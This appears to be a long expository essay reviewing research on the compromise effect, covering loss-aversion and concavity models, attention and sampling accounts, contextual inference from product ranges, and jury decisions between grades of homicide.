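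The compromise effect also seems fragile when the options are hard to compare. Spektor and colleagues found no published experiment with a significant compromise effect in a common perceptual task, where people pick the largest of several rectangles that differ in height and width. The effect also reverses when people learn about bets by repeatedly observing their outcomes instead of reading the odds and prizes. Swapping the rows and columns of a table can reverse it too, and time pressure can weaken it. Spektor and colleagues suggest that people need to know the options precisely enough to recognize the middle one. That could explain why non-numerical attributes strengthen the effect in some experiments and vague ones remove it in others, since a label such as "low" or "high" isn't a number but is still easy to rank.

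Simonson himself has warned against reading too much into such experiments. Many researchers think preferences are constructed, meaning that people work out what they want while choosing instead of consulting a fixed ranking. In a 2008 essay, as Neumann and colleagues summarize it, he argued that preference reversals are so easy to demonstrate that scholars may have overstated how much people construct their preferences. He made no exception for extremeness aversion. He questions how much of ordinary choice these effects explain, but he hasn't rejected the effects themselves. According to *50 Years of Context Effects* (Evangelidis, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored, there is extensive evidence that the choice set can sway preferences.

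### What size of shift to expect

When the composer adds a high-quality extreme to an imaginary choice between products with clearly ranked attributes, it is reasonable to expect the target's relative share to rise by 15 to 20 points. The Minolta experiment found a rise of 22 points, and some experiments have found more than 30. For a real purchase that people can decline, about 10 points is a better guess, but that figure depends heavily on one laboratory's work with toothpaste and shampoo, so a shift close to zero wouldn't be surprising. The shift should also be smaller when the composer adds a cheap option to draw people down from an expensive one, or when people can't easily tell which option is in the middle.

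Suppose bakery owners split evenly between the market stall and the second shop, and the assistant adds a much bolder plan. A 10-point shift would raise the second shop's relative share from 50% to 60%. If 5% of owners chose the bold plan, 57% would choose the second shop. If 20% chose it, 48% would choose the second shop, slightly fewer than before, and 32% would choose the stall. These figures assume that owners respond to business plans as shoppers respond to products, which none of these experiments tested.

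## Why does a middle position make an option more attractive?

Adding a bold plan doesn't change the market stall or the second shop, so researchers need to explain how it changes people's choice between them. Most explanations assume that people judge options against one another instead of one at a time, but they differ on what happens during the comparison.

### One large disadvantage or two small ones

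Simonson and Tversky's explanation is that people give disadvantages more weight than advantages. This extends the idea of loss aversion. Psychologists usually measure losses and gains relative to a person's current situation, but here people measure them relative to the other options in the set.

Suppose an adviser scores three plans on safety and possible gain. Plan A scores 9 on safety and 3 on gain, plan B scores 6 on both, and plan C scores 3 on safety and 9 on gain. A is 6 points behind C on gain, and C is 6 points behind A on safety. B is only 3 points behind A on safety and 3 points behind C on gain.

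Suppose that each point of disadvantage counts twice as much as a point of advantage. If only A and B are available, each has a 3-point advantage and a 3-point disadvantage, so each gets 3 − 6 = −3 and they tie. Adding C gives A another 6 − 12 = −6 from the comparison with C, for a total of −9. B gets only another −3, for a total of −6, and C ends up at −9 like A. B is now ahead, although its own scores have not changed. If disadvantages counted the same as advantages, every total would be zero and there would be no compromise effect.

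### Counting up from the lowest level

This calculation treats every option as a reference point for every other, as *Context-Dependent Preferences* does. Simonson and Tversky also gave a simpler formula, which measures each attribute from its lowest level in the set:

value = *f*(safety − lowest safety in the set) + *f*(gain − lowest gain in the set)

If the function *f* is concave, each extra point adds less value than the one before. (The full version also gives each attribute a weight, which can change with the set.) With the square root as *f*, the three plans have these values:

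| | A (9, 3) | B (6, 6) | C (3, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value when only A and B are available | √3 + √0 = 1.73 | √0 + √3 = 1.73 | |
| Value when all three are available | √6 + √0 = 2.45 | √3 + √3 = 3.46 | √0 + √6 = 2.45 |
| Share of choices among all three | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Adding C lowers the minimum safety score from 6 to 3, which puts both A and B three points further above the minimum. The extra points add only 0.72 to A's value because A was already three points above the minimum, but they add 1.73 to the value of B, which started at the minimum.

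The last row uses a logit rule with a scale of one, which makes an option's share proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. B's share relative to A rises from 50% to 73%. These numbers are only illustrative because the scores, the square root and the scale are all arbitrary. Another scale would give a larger or smaller shift.

If *f* is concave on both attributes, the formula implies a compromise effect. If it is concave on one and linear on the other, the formula implies polarization. Suppose people still take the square root for safety but count every point of gain equally, at 0.58 a point so that A and B still tie as a pair. The shares among all three plans are then 15% for A, 42% for B and 42% for C. B has gained on A but is level with C, just as it would be if B and C were the only plans. People now avoid only A, the low-gain end, because its only strength is its extra safety,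 and each extra point of safety adds less than the one before.

The formula doesn't easily explain the cassette player result, in which adding a mid-line Sony greatly raised the top Sony's share relative to the cheap Emerson. A middle option doesn't change the lowest level of either attribute, so the formula gives each extreme the same value as before. It could explain the result only if the attribute weights also changed, or if the mid-line Sony appealed mainly to people who would otherwise have bought the Emerson.

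### Do the formulas predict choices?

In *Extending Compromise Effect Models to Complex Buying Situations and Other Context Effects*, Kivetz, Netzer and Srinivasan (2004) discuss their tests of such formulas against value maximization. They started from estimates of how much each person valued each level of each attribute, regardless of the options on offer. Market researchers obtain such estimates with conjoint analysis, a survey method. The standard model uses these values unchanged to predict what someone will choose from a set. The context models first adjust them, either by giving losses extra weight or by applying a concave function to the distance from the lowest level in the set.

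The context models predicted choices better than the standard model. They also outperformed a stronger version of the standard model that corrected for possible biases in measuring people's values, so measurement error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Models with a single reference point did better than those that compared each option with every other, which counts against the first calculation above.

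However, Kivetz and colleagues could not separate loss aversion from concavity, because they found the two equivalent both in theory and in their data. For loudspeakers, people showed more extremeness aversion for power than for price. One model represented this as stronger loss aversion for power, and the other as a more concave function for price. They describe their formulas as "as-if" models, which can capture the effect whatever process produces it.

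The concavity formula can also produce the attraction effect. Suppose the adviser offers plans A and B along with a decoy that scores 5 on both attributes. The decoy lowers the minimum safety score by one point, which adds 1.00 to B's value but only 0.27 to A's, so B moves ahead.

The formulas also imply that an extreme option can affect choices even when it is unavailable, provided people include it in the comparison. Simonson's data on calculator batteries, which Simonson and Tversky report, support this. Students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. Among students who also saw a 10-hour battery marked as unavailable, 66% chose the 12-hour battery, compared with 40% of those who saw an unavailable 16-hour battery instead.

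Both groups chose between the same two batteries, so the extra battery can't have changed the shares by drawing choices away from either one. Differences in the students' tastes are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the students might still have inferred something about batteries from the range they saw.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Simonson originally proposed that people choose the option they can best justify. Unlike the formulas, this explanation directly predicts that an audience will affect people's choices. His evidence for that prediction was mixed.

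His think-aloud transcripts are weaker support than they seem. Many students gave the middle position as their reason, but Simonson and Tversky point out that people are sometimes unaware of context effects and sometimes use the context to justify their choices. Someone who prefers the middle option because of loss aversion could still sincerely call it a good compromise.

A larger compromise effect in groups than in individuals wouldn't show that people choose the middle option because it is easier to defend. Kivetz and colleagues expect context effects to be larger in groups, because members know that the others are evaluating them. But they also describe a marketing chief who wants the most sophisticated software and a finance chief who wants the cheapest. These two may settle on the middle product because they disagree, even if neither finds it easier to defend.

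### Building up evidence from comparisons

Psychologists have also tried to model the steps of a decision with sequential-sampling models, in which evidence for each option builds up until one is far enough ahead. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) presents such a model, based on eye-tracking studies showing that people tend to compare two options at a time on a single attribute.

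In this model, a car buyer might compare the prices of two cars. If the car being evaluated is cheaper, it gains one unit of evidence, however large the difference. However, the buyer will often overlook a difference of 10% or less. The buyer then makes other comparisons. When a car loses a comparison, its evidence stays the same.

The middle car gains because the buyer evaluates it more often. People tend to compare similar options, and the middle car is fairly similar to both of the others. Each car wins two of its four possible comparisons, but the buyer makes more comparisons involving the middle one. With Noguchi and Stewart's formula and settings, a buyer in the earlier example would be evaluating plan B about 42% of the time, and A and C about 29% each. Eye-tracking data fit this account, since people look back and forth more often between the middle option and each extreme than between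 the two extremes.

The model also predicts that numbers from outside the option set can influence a choice. In a field experiment by Stewart's group, shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a 55% chance of winning £0.50 and a 15% chance of winning £1.50. The more prices on a shopper's receipt fell between those two amounts, the more likely the shopper was to choose the £1.50 prize. According to the model, the shoppers still had those prices in mind, and £1.50 exceeds more of them than £0.50 does. Loss aversion among the options on offer wouldn't predict this.

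Noguchi and Stewart treat loss aversion as a result of how people compare each amount with the others they see. Experimenters often use a wider range for gains than for losses, such as gains of up to £40 and losses of up to £20. A £10 loss is then bigger than half of the losses, while a £10 gain is bigger than only a quarter of the gains, so the loss seems larger. When Stewart's group gave gains and losses the same range, loss aversion was weak or absent, and when they made the range of losses wider, it reversed. If loss aversion depends on the range of numbers people see, it can't be the basic explanation for why the range of options matters.

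An older model, multialternative decision field theory, explains the same effect by proposing that evidence for one option suppresses evidence for similar options. The middle option is similar to both extremes, so evidence for the two extremes tends to be high when evidence for the middle option is low. The extremes then split the choices between them, whereas the middle option doesn't have to split the choices made when the evidence favors it. Noguchi and Stewart compared this model, their own and a third one on new choices among consumer goods. Theirs did about as well as the others, so the choices alone don't show which process people use.

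### Does attention cause the effect?

Eye-tracking doesn't show whether attention causes a preference or follows from it. In *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects*, Trueblood, Liu and colleagues therefore tried to change what people attended to.

In one model, every comparison raises one option's evidence and lowers the other's by the same amount, so disadvantages get no extra weight. People spend longer comparing similar options. In a set with a middle option and two equally good extremes, no option gains evidence on average. But evidence for the middle option fluctuates the most, so that option is the most likely to reach the decision threshold first. If people spent longer comparing dissimilar options instead, the compromise effect should reverse. Loss aversion does not predict this reversal.

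In the test, 99 people recruited online chose which of three businesses to invest in, based on ratings from two financial advisers. Before each choice, one group identified the two businesses with the most similar ratings from each adviser, and the other group identified the two with the least similar ratings. The middle business had a relative share of 62% in the group that looked for similarities and 56% in the group that looked for differences. The gap was in the predicted direction but small compared with the uncertainty in the two estimates, and the reversal did not occur.

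Trueblood and colleagues think the table's layout interfered, because people find it easier to compare neighbouring rows. In the group that looked for differences, the middle business had a 65% share when it was also on the middle row, and 51% to 53% when it wasn't. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from an exploratory analysis done after the main prediction had failed, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment that controls the layout.

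### Rectangles, where there is nothing to lose

If loss aversion causes the compromise effect, the effect should disappear when no attribute is good or bad. Trueblood and three co-authors (2013) tested this by asking 63 students to pick the largest of three rectangles. In the compromise trials, the rectangles had equal areas, but one was between the other two in height and width. A tall rectangle isn't better than a wide one, and the students got no feedback, so they lost nothing by choosing one over another.

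After the researchers excluded four inaccurate participants, students chose a rectangle 42% of the time when it was in the middle and 40% when it was at an end. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.054), although 66% of the students showed it. Trueblood concluded that an explanation covering both shopping and perception can't rest on loss aversion. One could restate the theory to mean that people pay more attention to negative differences than to positive ones, but it is unclear why they would do so when judging rectangles.

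A two-point difference supports that argument only weakly. The same paper lists a gap of 16 points in Simonson's study of consumer goods and 10 points in a task where people drew inferences from evidence. Perhaps a general feature of comparison produces a small effect everywhere, and something specific to preferences, such as loss aversion, accounts for the rest of the effect.

A later experiment with 75 participants makes the result for rectangles even less certain. Trueblood and colleagues reanalysed its data by screen position and found that the target's relative share was 57% to 59% when the target was in the centre of the screen, but only 41% to 47% when its rival was in the centre. The average across all six left-to-right orders is about 51%, so the overall effect is close to zero. Loss aversion predicts this for rectangles, but attention models can also explain it if position on the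 screen matters more than similarity.

### Relative coding of value

A neuron can fire only so fast, so the brain has to fit a wide range of values into a limited range of activity. It can do this by encoding each value relative to others. Landry and Webb (2019), in *Pairwise Normalization*, cite evidence that neural activity representing one option's value falls as the value of another option rises. In their theory of choice, an option that scores *x* on an attribute is compared with one that scores *y* by computing *x* / (*x* + *y*). The option's total value is the sum of these fractions across all attributes and all the other options.

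When A and B are the only plans, A's value is 9/15 + 3/9 = 0.93 and B's is 6/15 + 6/9 = 1.07. So B wins even before C is added, whereas the two plans tie under the square-root formula. With two options and two attributes, the option whose scores have the larger product always wins, which here is B, with 36 against A's 27.

Suppose A's gain score is 4 instead of 3, so that A and B are evenly matched, each with a product of 36. If the new extreme, C, scores 4 on safety and 9 on gain, its product is also 36, all three plans get the same value, and there is no compromise effect. If C is slightly worse, scoring 3 and 9, B moves just ahead of A. If C is better than both, scoring 4 and 12, B falls just behind A.

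For an evenly matched pair, this basic version therefore implies a compromise effect only when people like the new extreme less than the original two options. Loss aversion and the square-root formula imply one even when all three options are equally good. Experimenters could distinguish between the theories by measuring how people split between each pair of options, then adding extremes of different quality. Landry and Webb offer a more flexible version with one free parameter.

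Relative coding explains some behaviour unrelated to middle options. Many people will drive twenty minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator but not on a $125 jacket, presumably because they judge the saving as a proportion of the price. Landry and Webb's theory predicts this, unlike the model in *Context-Dependent Preferences*. But Noguchi and Stewart also measure differences as fractions, so this example doesn't favour relative coding over their model.

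### Avoiding extremes without a trade-off

All these theories apply to a choice among options with several attributes. The studies in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* suggest that people also avoid extremes when they estimate a single number. People tend to keep such estimates too close to a number they have just considered, which is called anchoring. The usual explanations are that people adjust from that number only until they reach a plausible value, or that a small number makes larger ones seem larger still. The paper proposes that people also adjust too little because a big adjustment feels extreme.

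In the study with limits of 6 to 15, people adjusted an expert's prediction of a basketball score. Of those with the lowest limit, 44% adjusted it by at least 6 points, compared with 57% of those with the highest, even though the payment scheme gave people with the lower limit more reason to adjust by the full amount allowed.

Another study tested whether participants with higher limits made larger adjustments only because they had seen more extreme numbers. Everyone saw the same scale of possible scores, but some scores had no button to select them. Even then, 39% adjusted by at least 5 points when the limit was 14, compared with 19% when the limit was 5.

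The last study had no limits. Participants first said whether the number of hits in a baseball game would be within a certain distance of the expert's prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who considered a distance of 1 hit adjusted the prediction by an average of 2.8 hits, and those who considered a distance of 9 adjusted it by 4.0.

These estimates involved no trade-off between attributes, so an extreme answer had no disadvantage that loss aversion could magnify. According to *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring*, moderate values may instead seem safer, more likely to be right, or both.

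### Which explanation does the evidence favour?

The evidence is strongest for the broad idea that people value options relative to one another. The results with unavailable batteries and the success of context models in predicting choices both support it. Loss aversion is a convenient way to describe the result, but it is unlikely to be the only cause, because loss aversion depends on the range of numbers people see, and people also avoid extremes when nothing is at stake on a second attribute. The rectangle results add little to the case against loss aversion because the effect there is so small.

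Pairwise comparison is the most convincing account of how people process the options, because it fits where they look. The evidence that attention produces the preference is weaker, since the experiment designed to reverse the effect did not reverse it. Several causes may also favour the middle together. A person could compare similar plans more often, dislike large disadvantages and want a choice that is easy to defend.

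The explanations differ on what would change a bakery owner's choice. If attention to neighbouring plans matters, moving the second-shop plan from the middle of a list to the end should weaken its advantage, even though it still lies between the other two plans in risk and profit. Loss aversion gives no reason to expect that. If the owner mainly wants a plan she can defend, the order should matter less than whether she has to explain her decision to a business partner.

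## What do people infer from the range they are offered?

A new option can also change someone's mind by giving them information. In a thought experiment by the decision theorists Luce and Raiffa, a diner offered salmon or steak picks the salmon. The waiter then mentions that the kitchen is also serving frog legs, and the diner switches to steak. He infers that a restaurant that serves frog legs probably has a good chef, so he is less worried about a burnt steak.

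In the version of this story in Srivastava and Schrater's *Rational inference of relative preferences*, salmon is the better order 70% of the time in cheap restaurants, and steak is the better order 70% of the time in upscale ones. If the frog legs make the diner 80% sure that the restaurant is upscale, steak has a 62% chance of being the better order (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%), so he is right to switch.

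The diner is making a contextual inference, which means he treats the selection of options he is offered as information about quality, what is normal, or what would suit him. If the compromise effect works this way, people who switch to the middle option may be reasoning well from limited evidence.

### Knowing only that you are average

*A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect* (Wernerfelt, 1995) argues that fully rational consumers can use what the market offers to work out what would suit them. They can do this because they have some idea of how their tastes compare with other people's, even though they don't know exactly how much they would value each product.

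Suppose an American tourist wants a lemonade in a French café that lists its cup sizes in centilitres. She has no idea how much 30 centilitres is, but she knows that she usually drinks about as much as other people. If the café sells cups of 20, 30 and 40 centilitres, her best guess is the 30. In the café next door, which sells cups of 30, 40 and 50, her best guess would be the 40. Her choice between the 30 and the 40 depends on which café she is in, although she is equally thirsty in both.

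The same reasoning can shift the choices of a whole group. Suppose customers know how thirsty they are compared with other people, but not what a centilitre is. With two cups, they assume each suits half of all customers. With three, they assume the middle cup suits the middle half and the other two suit a quarter each.

| Customers ranked by thirst | Choice from 30 and 40 cl | Choice from 30, 40 and 50 cl |
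|---|---|---|
| Least thirsty quarter | 30 | 30 |
| Second quarter | 30 | 40 |
| Third quarter | 40 | 40 |
| Thirstiest quarter | 40 | 50 |

Adding the 50-centilitre cup raises the 40's share from 50% to 67% among customers who buy either the 30 or the 40. It leads the second quarter of customers to switch from the 30 to the 40, though none of them buys the 50. Standard value maximization rules this out only because it assumes that people learn nothing from the set of options.

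Wernerfelt's reasoning produces a compromise effect in the overall shares only if people expect the middle option to suit more than an equal share of customers, or if an unusually large number of them think of themselves as average. If customers thought each of the three cups suited a third of them, each cup would get a third of the choices, and the 40's relative share would stay at 50%. Some customers would still switch from the 30 to the 40, but others would offset them by switching from the 40 to the 50.

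Sharpe, Staelin and Huber (2008), in *Using Extremeness Aversion to Fight Obesity*, ran three studies in which the same people chose soft drinks from different sets of sizes. They chose larger drinks when the smallest size was removed or a larger one was added. Sharpe and colleagues attribute this to extremeness aversion and insensitivity to price. Inference from the menu may also contribute, but people who have bought soft drinks for years should need less guidance from it than the tourist does.

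### How much of the effect is inference?

Wernerfelt showed by argument that inference could produce the compromise effect. In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, Prelec, Wernerfelt and Zettelmeyer (1997) tried to measure how much of the effect comes from inference.

They ran a standard context-effect experiment, varying which products were available, and also measured where participants thought each product lay on a line from low price and quality to high price and quality. Economists call this a Hotelling line, after Harold Hotelling. Each buyer's taste is also a point on the line, and buyers prefer the product closest to that point.

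Suppose people place a $240 camera 70% of the way along the line when the only other camera costs $170, but at 50% when a $470 camera is also available. A buyer who thinks her own taste is at 50% will find that the $240 camera suits her exactly once the $470 camera is added. Prelec and colleagues used the measured positions to predict how much choices would shift if inference were the only cause, then compared the prediction with the actual shift.

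For the products tested, inference accounted for two-thirds of the average context effect. It also accounted for about half of the variance between product categories, so categories with a larger predicted shift tended to have a larger actual one.

The two-thirds figure may overstate the role of deliberate reasoning. A $240 camera can look cheap beside a $470 one even to someone who has inferred nothing about what other people buy. If that impression also changes where people place the camera on the line, the method counts it as inference. Even with such impressions included, inference leaves a third of the average effect unexplained.

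### Why a range might be informative

The tourist's reasoning only works if the cups on the menu reflect how much people drink. *Contextual Inference in Markets* (Kamenica, 2008) explains why a seller's range might reflect what buyers want. In its model, only some buyers know which product suits them. The firm has a reason to stock what these buyers want, so the others can learn from its range.

An uninformed buyer who can see the firm's entire product line only needs to know where her tastes rank among everyone else's. But each product adds a fixed cost, so a firm may leave some out. A buyer who sees only two cameras can't tell whether they are the cheap and medium models or the medium and expensive ones, so she relies more on what she believed beforehand. Her choice from a short menu can therefore conflict with her choice from a long one, even though she makes the best use of her information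 each time.

The model also explains why people sometimes buy less when offered more options. Suppose an ice cream shop adds flavours in order of popularity, and 60% of customers would like the first, 40% the second and 20% the third. A customer who knows nothing about the flavours and picks at random has a 50% chance of liking her choice if the shop sells the first two, but only a 40% chance if it sells all three. Overcoming Bias' *Why We Like Middle Options, Small Menus*, a blog post that quotes Kamenica's introduction at length, suggests that contextual inference explains much of such consumer behaviour.

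Once buyers learn from the range, however, the firm has a reason to distort it. Kamenica shows that a firm may introduce a premium loss leader, an expensive product of excessively high quality that loses money but increases demand for the firm's other products. Suppose a shop makes $20 on each basic camera and $50 on each medium one, and spends $1,000 a year stocking a luxury camera that nobody buys. If the luxury camera leads at least 34 customers a year to buy the medium camera instead of the basic one, the extra $30 from each more than covers the cost.

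### What buyers need to know

A buyer who understands this incentive should be less impressed by the luxury camera. Suppose that in half of all towns most people want high quality, and shops there always stock a luxury camera because it sells. In the other half most people want something basic, but some shops stock a luxury camera anyway, for show. A visitor who doesn't know which kind of town she is in can use Bayes' rule to calculate what the camera implies:

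| Share of shops in basic towns that stock a luxury camera for show | Chance that people in a town with a luxury camera want high quality |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% |

If every shop stocks one, seeing the camera gives the visitor no information, and her belief should not change. If she assumes that shops never do this when they all do, she will be certain that people want high quality even in towns where most of them don't.

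Knowing the correct figure makes her beliefs right on average, but not in every town. If half the shops in basic towns stock a luxury camera for show, then when she sees one, she should believe there is a 67% chance that people in that town want high quality. That is too high if the town is basic and too low if it isn't. Some rational buyers will therefore still spend too much because of a camera that is only there to influence them.

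To make this inference, buyers therefore have to know how their own tastes rank, whether enough other customers are well informed for the range to follow demand, and how often sellers add products for effect. Antler and Spiegler (2025) discuss a similar requirement in the theory of market prices, where rational traders can work backwards from a price to the hidden facts behind it and choose as well as if everyone knew those facts. This result relies heavily on the traders making flawless inferences. The same problem applies to ranges, and shoppers rarely know why a shop stocks what it does.

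### Conclusions that don't favour the middle

People may also infer from the number of options how much to care about quality. Bertini, Wathieu and Iyengar's *The Discriminating Consumer* reports three controlled experiments and one natural experiment. When a range contained many alternatives, people were willing to pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones. The proposed explanation is that people aren't sure how much quality matters, so when a crowded range suggests that other customers care about small differences, they decide that they should too.

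Columbia Business School's *How Consumers Discriminate* describes an experiment with Sauvignon Blanc. People who saw 27 wines would pay significantly less for a bottle from the cheapest price tier, and significantly more for one from the average tier, than people who saw 9 wines.

This might help explain polarization, whose cause the early experiments did not firmly establish. Adding a mid-line cassette player reduced the cheap player's share far more than the expensive one's. If people take extra options between cheap and expensive as a sign that quality is worth paying for, the cheapest product should lose the most share. But going from two cassette players to three is a much smaller change than going from 9 wines to 27, so the connection is speculative.

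Another inference does count against extremes. *Jack of All Trades or Master of One* (2006) discusses compensatory reasoning, the assumption that an option with an extreme value on one attribute performs worse on another. This assumption can come from the set itself as well as from general beliefs such as "expensive things are better made." A shopper might suspect that the most powerful loudspeaker in a shop is unreliable, even though its description doesn't cover reliability. She would then have a reason to choose a less powerful one without thinking about what other customers want.

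### Taking the information away

If the compromise effect occurs because people infer something from the range they are offered, it should disappear when the range gives them no new information. The follow-up to the Minolta experiment comes close to testing this, because everyone looked through the same five cameras before choosing, so they all knew equally well what the market offered. The compromise effect still occurred, although the researchers gave no figures for its size.

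This counts against the idea that the $470 camera shifts choices only by revealing how expensive cameras can be. Participants who knew what was on the market might still have treated the set in front of them as a hint about which cameras people usually consider, but a hint from two or three cameras should matter less to someone who has just looked through five.

The experiments with unavailable options are less useful here than they first appear. In Simonson's battery experiment, students were more likely to choose the 12-hour battery when they saw an unavailable 10-hour battery than when they saw an unavailable 16-hour one. He found a similar shift with apartments. When students chose between an apartment in fair condition 6 miles away and a nicer one 11 miles away, 50% chose the one 6 miles away. That share rose to 66% when students also saw an unavailable apartment that was 1 mile away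 but in worse condition.

An unavailable option can't take customers from the others, but people can still learn from it. A shopper who sees that a 16-hour battery is sold out may still conclude that 12 hours is rather short. She may also wonder whether the longer-lasting one sold out because it was popular.

A more relevant feature of Simonson's questionnaire is that it gave the range of every attribute across all brands on the market. In the calculator problem, for example, students read that calculators had between 6 and 98 functions and a 0.5% to 15% chance of needing repair. They therefore didn't need to infer the market's range from the three calculators they were offered, but the compromise effect still occurred. A defender of the inference account could reply that the end points of a range don't show what most people buy. Nearly all buyers might want between 10 and 40 functions, in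 which case the three calculators could still seem a better guide than the full range.

The cleanest way to keep people from inferring anything from a set of options is to choose it at random and tell them so. *Comparisons and Choice* (Cunningham, 2011) describes an experiment by Jahedi in which participants could buy one $5 Starbucks voucher, two of them, or nothing. Two vouchers cost $4.20 together, and participants were told that the price of a single voucher was random. When that price was $4.00, 39% of participants bought two vouchers, and when it was $4.40, 47% did. Fewer than 0.5% bought the single voucher in either case, so almost nobody switched from one voucher to two.

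A random price contains no information about what vouchers are worth or what other people want, yet it still influenced choices. This shows that people can respond to a comparison they have good reason to ignore, but it isn't direct evidence about the compromise effect, because the test concerned an unattractive alternative rather than a middle option. Cunningham cites several other studies in which context effects persisted when researchers randomized the options.

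He suggests that such responses are heuristics, rules that work well in most circumstances but ignore some information. He compares them to optical illusions. Judging an object's size or brightness against its surroundings usually works well, but it can also produce illusions, which we continue to see even after someone explains them. Likewise, people may have learned from years of shopping that the middle of a range is usually acceptable, and continue to choose it even when the range is uninformative.

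That could also explain why Trueblood found a slight preference for the middle rectangle in a task that didn't involve other customers' tastes, though the effect was so small that it needs little explanation.

Another possible test is to show people two sets at once, but two competing explanations predict the same result. If people learn from the options they see, they should have the same information for both choices and so choose consistently. Cunningham's theory, in which seeing a larger number makes smaller differences feel less important, also predicts consistency. Cunningham cites a study by Mazar and colleagues in which the amounts people said they would pay depended on the list of prices they could choose from. The difference almost disappeared when people made the two judgments side by side, which fits both explanations.

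### Being unsure of your own preferences

A rational person could also show a compromise effect without learning anything about the market. In the theory of contextual deliberation, people don't know at first which option they would like best, but they can find out by thinking. Thinking takes effort, so they do it only when enough is at stake. According to *Contextual Deliberation and Preference Construction* (2016), the options in the set affect whether thinking is worth the effort, which can produce the compromise effect.

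Suppose a bakery owner doesn't know how ambitious she is. She believes there is a 40% chance she is cautious, a 30% chance she is moderate and a 30% chance she is ambitious. The table shows how satisfied she would be with each plan in each case.

| | Market stall | Second shop | Three new shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she is cautious (40%) | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| If she is moderate (30%) | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| If she is ambitious (30%) | 4 | 5 | 12 |
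| Average | 7.0 | 6.3 | 5.1 |

She can find out which type she is by spending a weekend thinking, but the effort takes 2 points off her satisfaction. If the only plans are the stall and the second shop, thinking raises her average satisfaction from 7.0 to 7.9 before that deduction. That gain is less than 2 points, so she chooses the stall without thinking it over. If she can also open three shops, thinking raises the average from 7.0 to 10.0, because she might discover that she is ambitious. She therefore thinks it over, and has a 30% chance of realizing that she wants the second shop.

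If many owners were in her position, all of them would choose the stall from the pair. With the third plan added, 40% would choose the stall, 30% the second shop and 30% the three shops. The second shop's share relative to the stall would rise from zero to 43%, and its absolute share would rise from zero to 30%, which violates regularity. The whole effect comes from the change in how carefully the owners think. If they thought carefully in both cases, adding the third plan would lower the second shop's relative share from 60% to 43%.

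*Testing the Role of Contextual Deliberation in the Compromise Effect* (Guo, 2022) tested this theory in five experiments with more than 1,000 participants. Response time positively mediated the compromise effect, meaning that part of the shift toward the middle was associated with people taking longer to decide. This fits Simonson's earlier finding that students who chose the middle option tended to think aloud for longer. But people may also decide slowly because they are torn, and those who remain torn may settle for the middle without having learned what they want. Response time alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

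Other accounts start from the same uncertainty. *Formal Models of Informal Processes* (2012) argues that some of the ad hoc formulas for the compromise effect follow from the principles of rational choice under risk. When people are unsure what they want, choosing a product is risky, and the middle option may be the safest.

Wanting a safe bet isn't enough to produce a compromise effect, though. The adviser's plans scored 9 on safety and 3 on gain (A), 6 on both (B), and 3 on safety and 9 on gain (C). If a client knows that only one of the two attributes will matter to her, but not which, then A will be worth either 9 or 3 to her, while B will be worth 6. If she dislikes risk, she will prefer B even before the adviser mentions C.

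A plan's position matters if she instead wants to limit how far she could fall short of the best plan available. With only A and B, either choice could leave her 3 points short. With C added, A could leave her 6 points short, because A scores 3 on gain and C scores 9. B could still leave her only 3 points short, so it becomes the safer choice. Simonson made a similar argument about people who expect an audience with unknown tastes to judge them. It is debatable whether her approach is fully rational, since C determines her preference between A and B even though she doesn't choose it.

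Srivastava and Schrater derive the effect from learning instead. In their model, people don't have a fixed value for each option and learn only which option was best in each set they encounter. A new option can then lower their opinion of the favourite if the favourite compares badly with it, and raise their opinion of the runner-up if the runner-up compares well. Switching to the runner-up is then rational given what the person has learned, but they show this with a model, not with new experiments on people.

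### When is the middle a good guide?

Choosing the middle option is sensible when someone knows little about the products, has reason to think her tastes are typical, and is choosing from a range shaped partly by well-informed customers. A tourist in a busy neighbourhood café meets all three conditions. The café would lose money if it filled its menu with cups that regular customers found too big or too small, so she can benefit from their experience by choosing the middle size, even if she doesn't understand the measurements on the menu.

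The same reasoning fails when the seller can profit from moving the range. Sharpe and colleagues conclude that a rational firm will drop its smaller drinks and add a larger one, because people then buy more. A customer who takes the new middle size as a sign of how much people normally drink will drink more than before, although nobody is thirstier. If most customers choose this way, the new middle size will sell well and seem to be what people want, and the range will no longer contain much information about their tastes.

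Someone who chooses the options can go further and use range framing, which means setting the extremes so that a particular option falls in the middle. An adviser who wants to sell a particular fund can place it between a very cautious one and an extremely risky one. The fund is then in the middle only because the adviser wants to sell it. A client who assumes that the three funds represent what investors like her usually buy has been misled, even if every fact about each fund is true. The same would apply to a bakery owner who assumed that an assistant's three plans showed what bakeries normally do.

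A client who knows how the adviser built the range can give it less weight, as the visitor does with the luxury camera once she knows that shops stock such cameras for show. This keeps her from drawing the wrong conclusion from the range, but it may not remove the whole effect, since the voucher buyers could see that the price was random and still responded to it. Someone who already knows how much risk she wants to take is in a better position, because she doesn't need to infer it from the range.

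## Does the effect appear in legal, medical and political choices?

Unlike a shopper choosing a camera, jurors, doctors and voters make choices that affect other people, often under rules about what they should consider. Someone else also sets their options. A legislature, for example, defines the grades of homicide, and a judge decides which of them a jury may consider. If the compromise effect also occurs in courtrooms, changing that list could change a verdict even when the evidence stays the same.

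### Two grades of homicide or three

The best-known legal tests are the five experiments in *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making* (Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1996). People judged the same option more favourably when it was intermediate than when it was extreme. The researchers also found an attraction effect.

Kelman and colleagues studied, among other questions, how jurors grade a killing. Some American jurisdictions let a jury choose between two grades of homicide, and others among three. The study gave some participants two grades and others three, while the facts of the case stayed the same. A juror who thinks a killing was manslaughter rather than murder has no obvious reason to change her mind just because the law also recognizes an even graver crime. Brest (2006), in *Amos Tversky's contributions to legal scholarship*, describes the effects of context as strong.

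She might have a reason if she could infer something about the case from the list, as the diner inferred from the frog legs that the restaurant had a good chef. She might suspect, for example, that a prosecutor who brings the most serious charge has strong evidence. That inference makes less sense when the list follows the state's criminal code.

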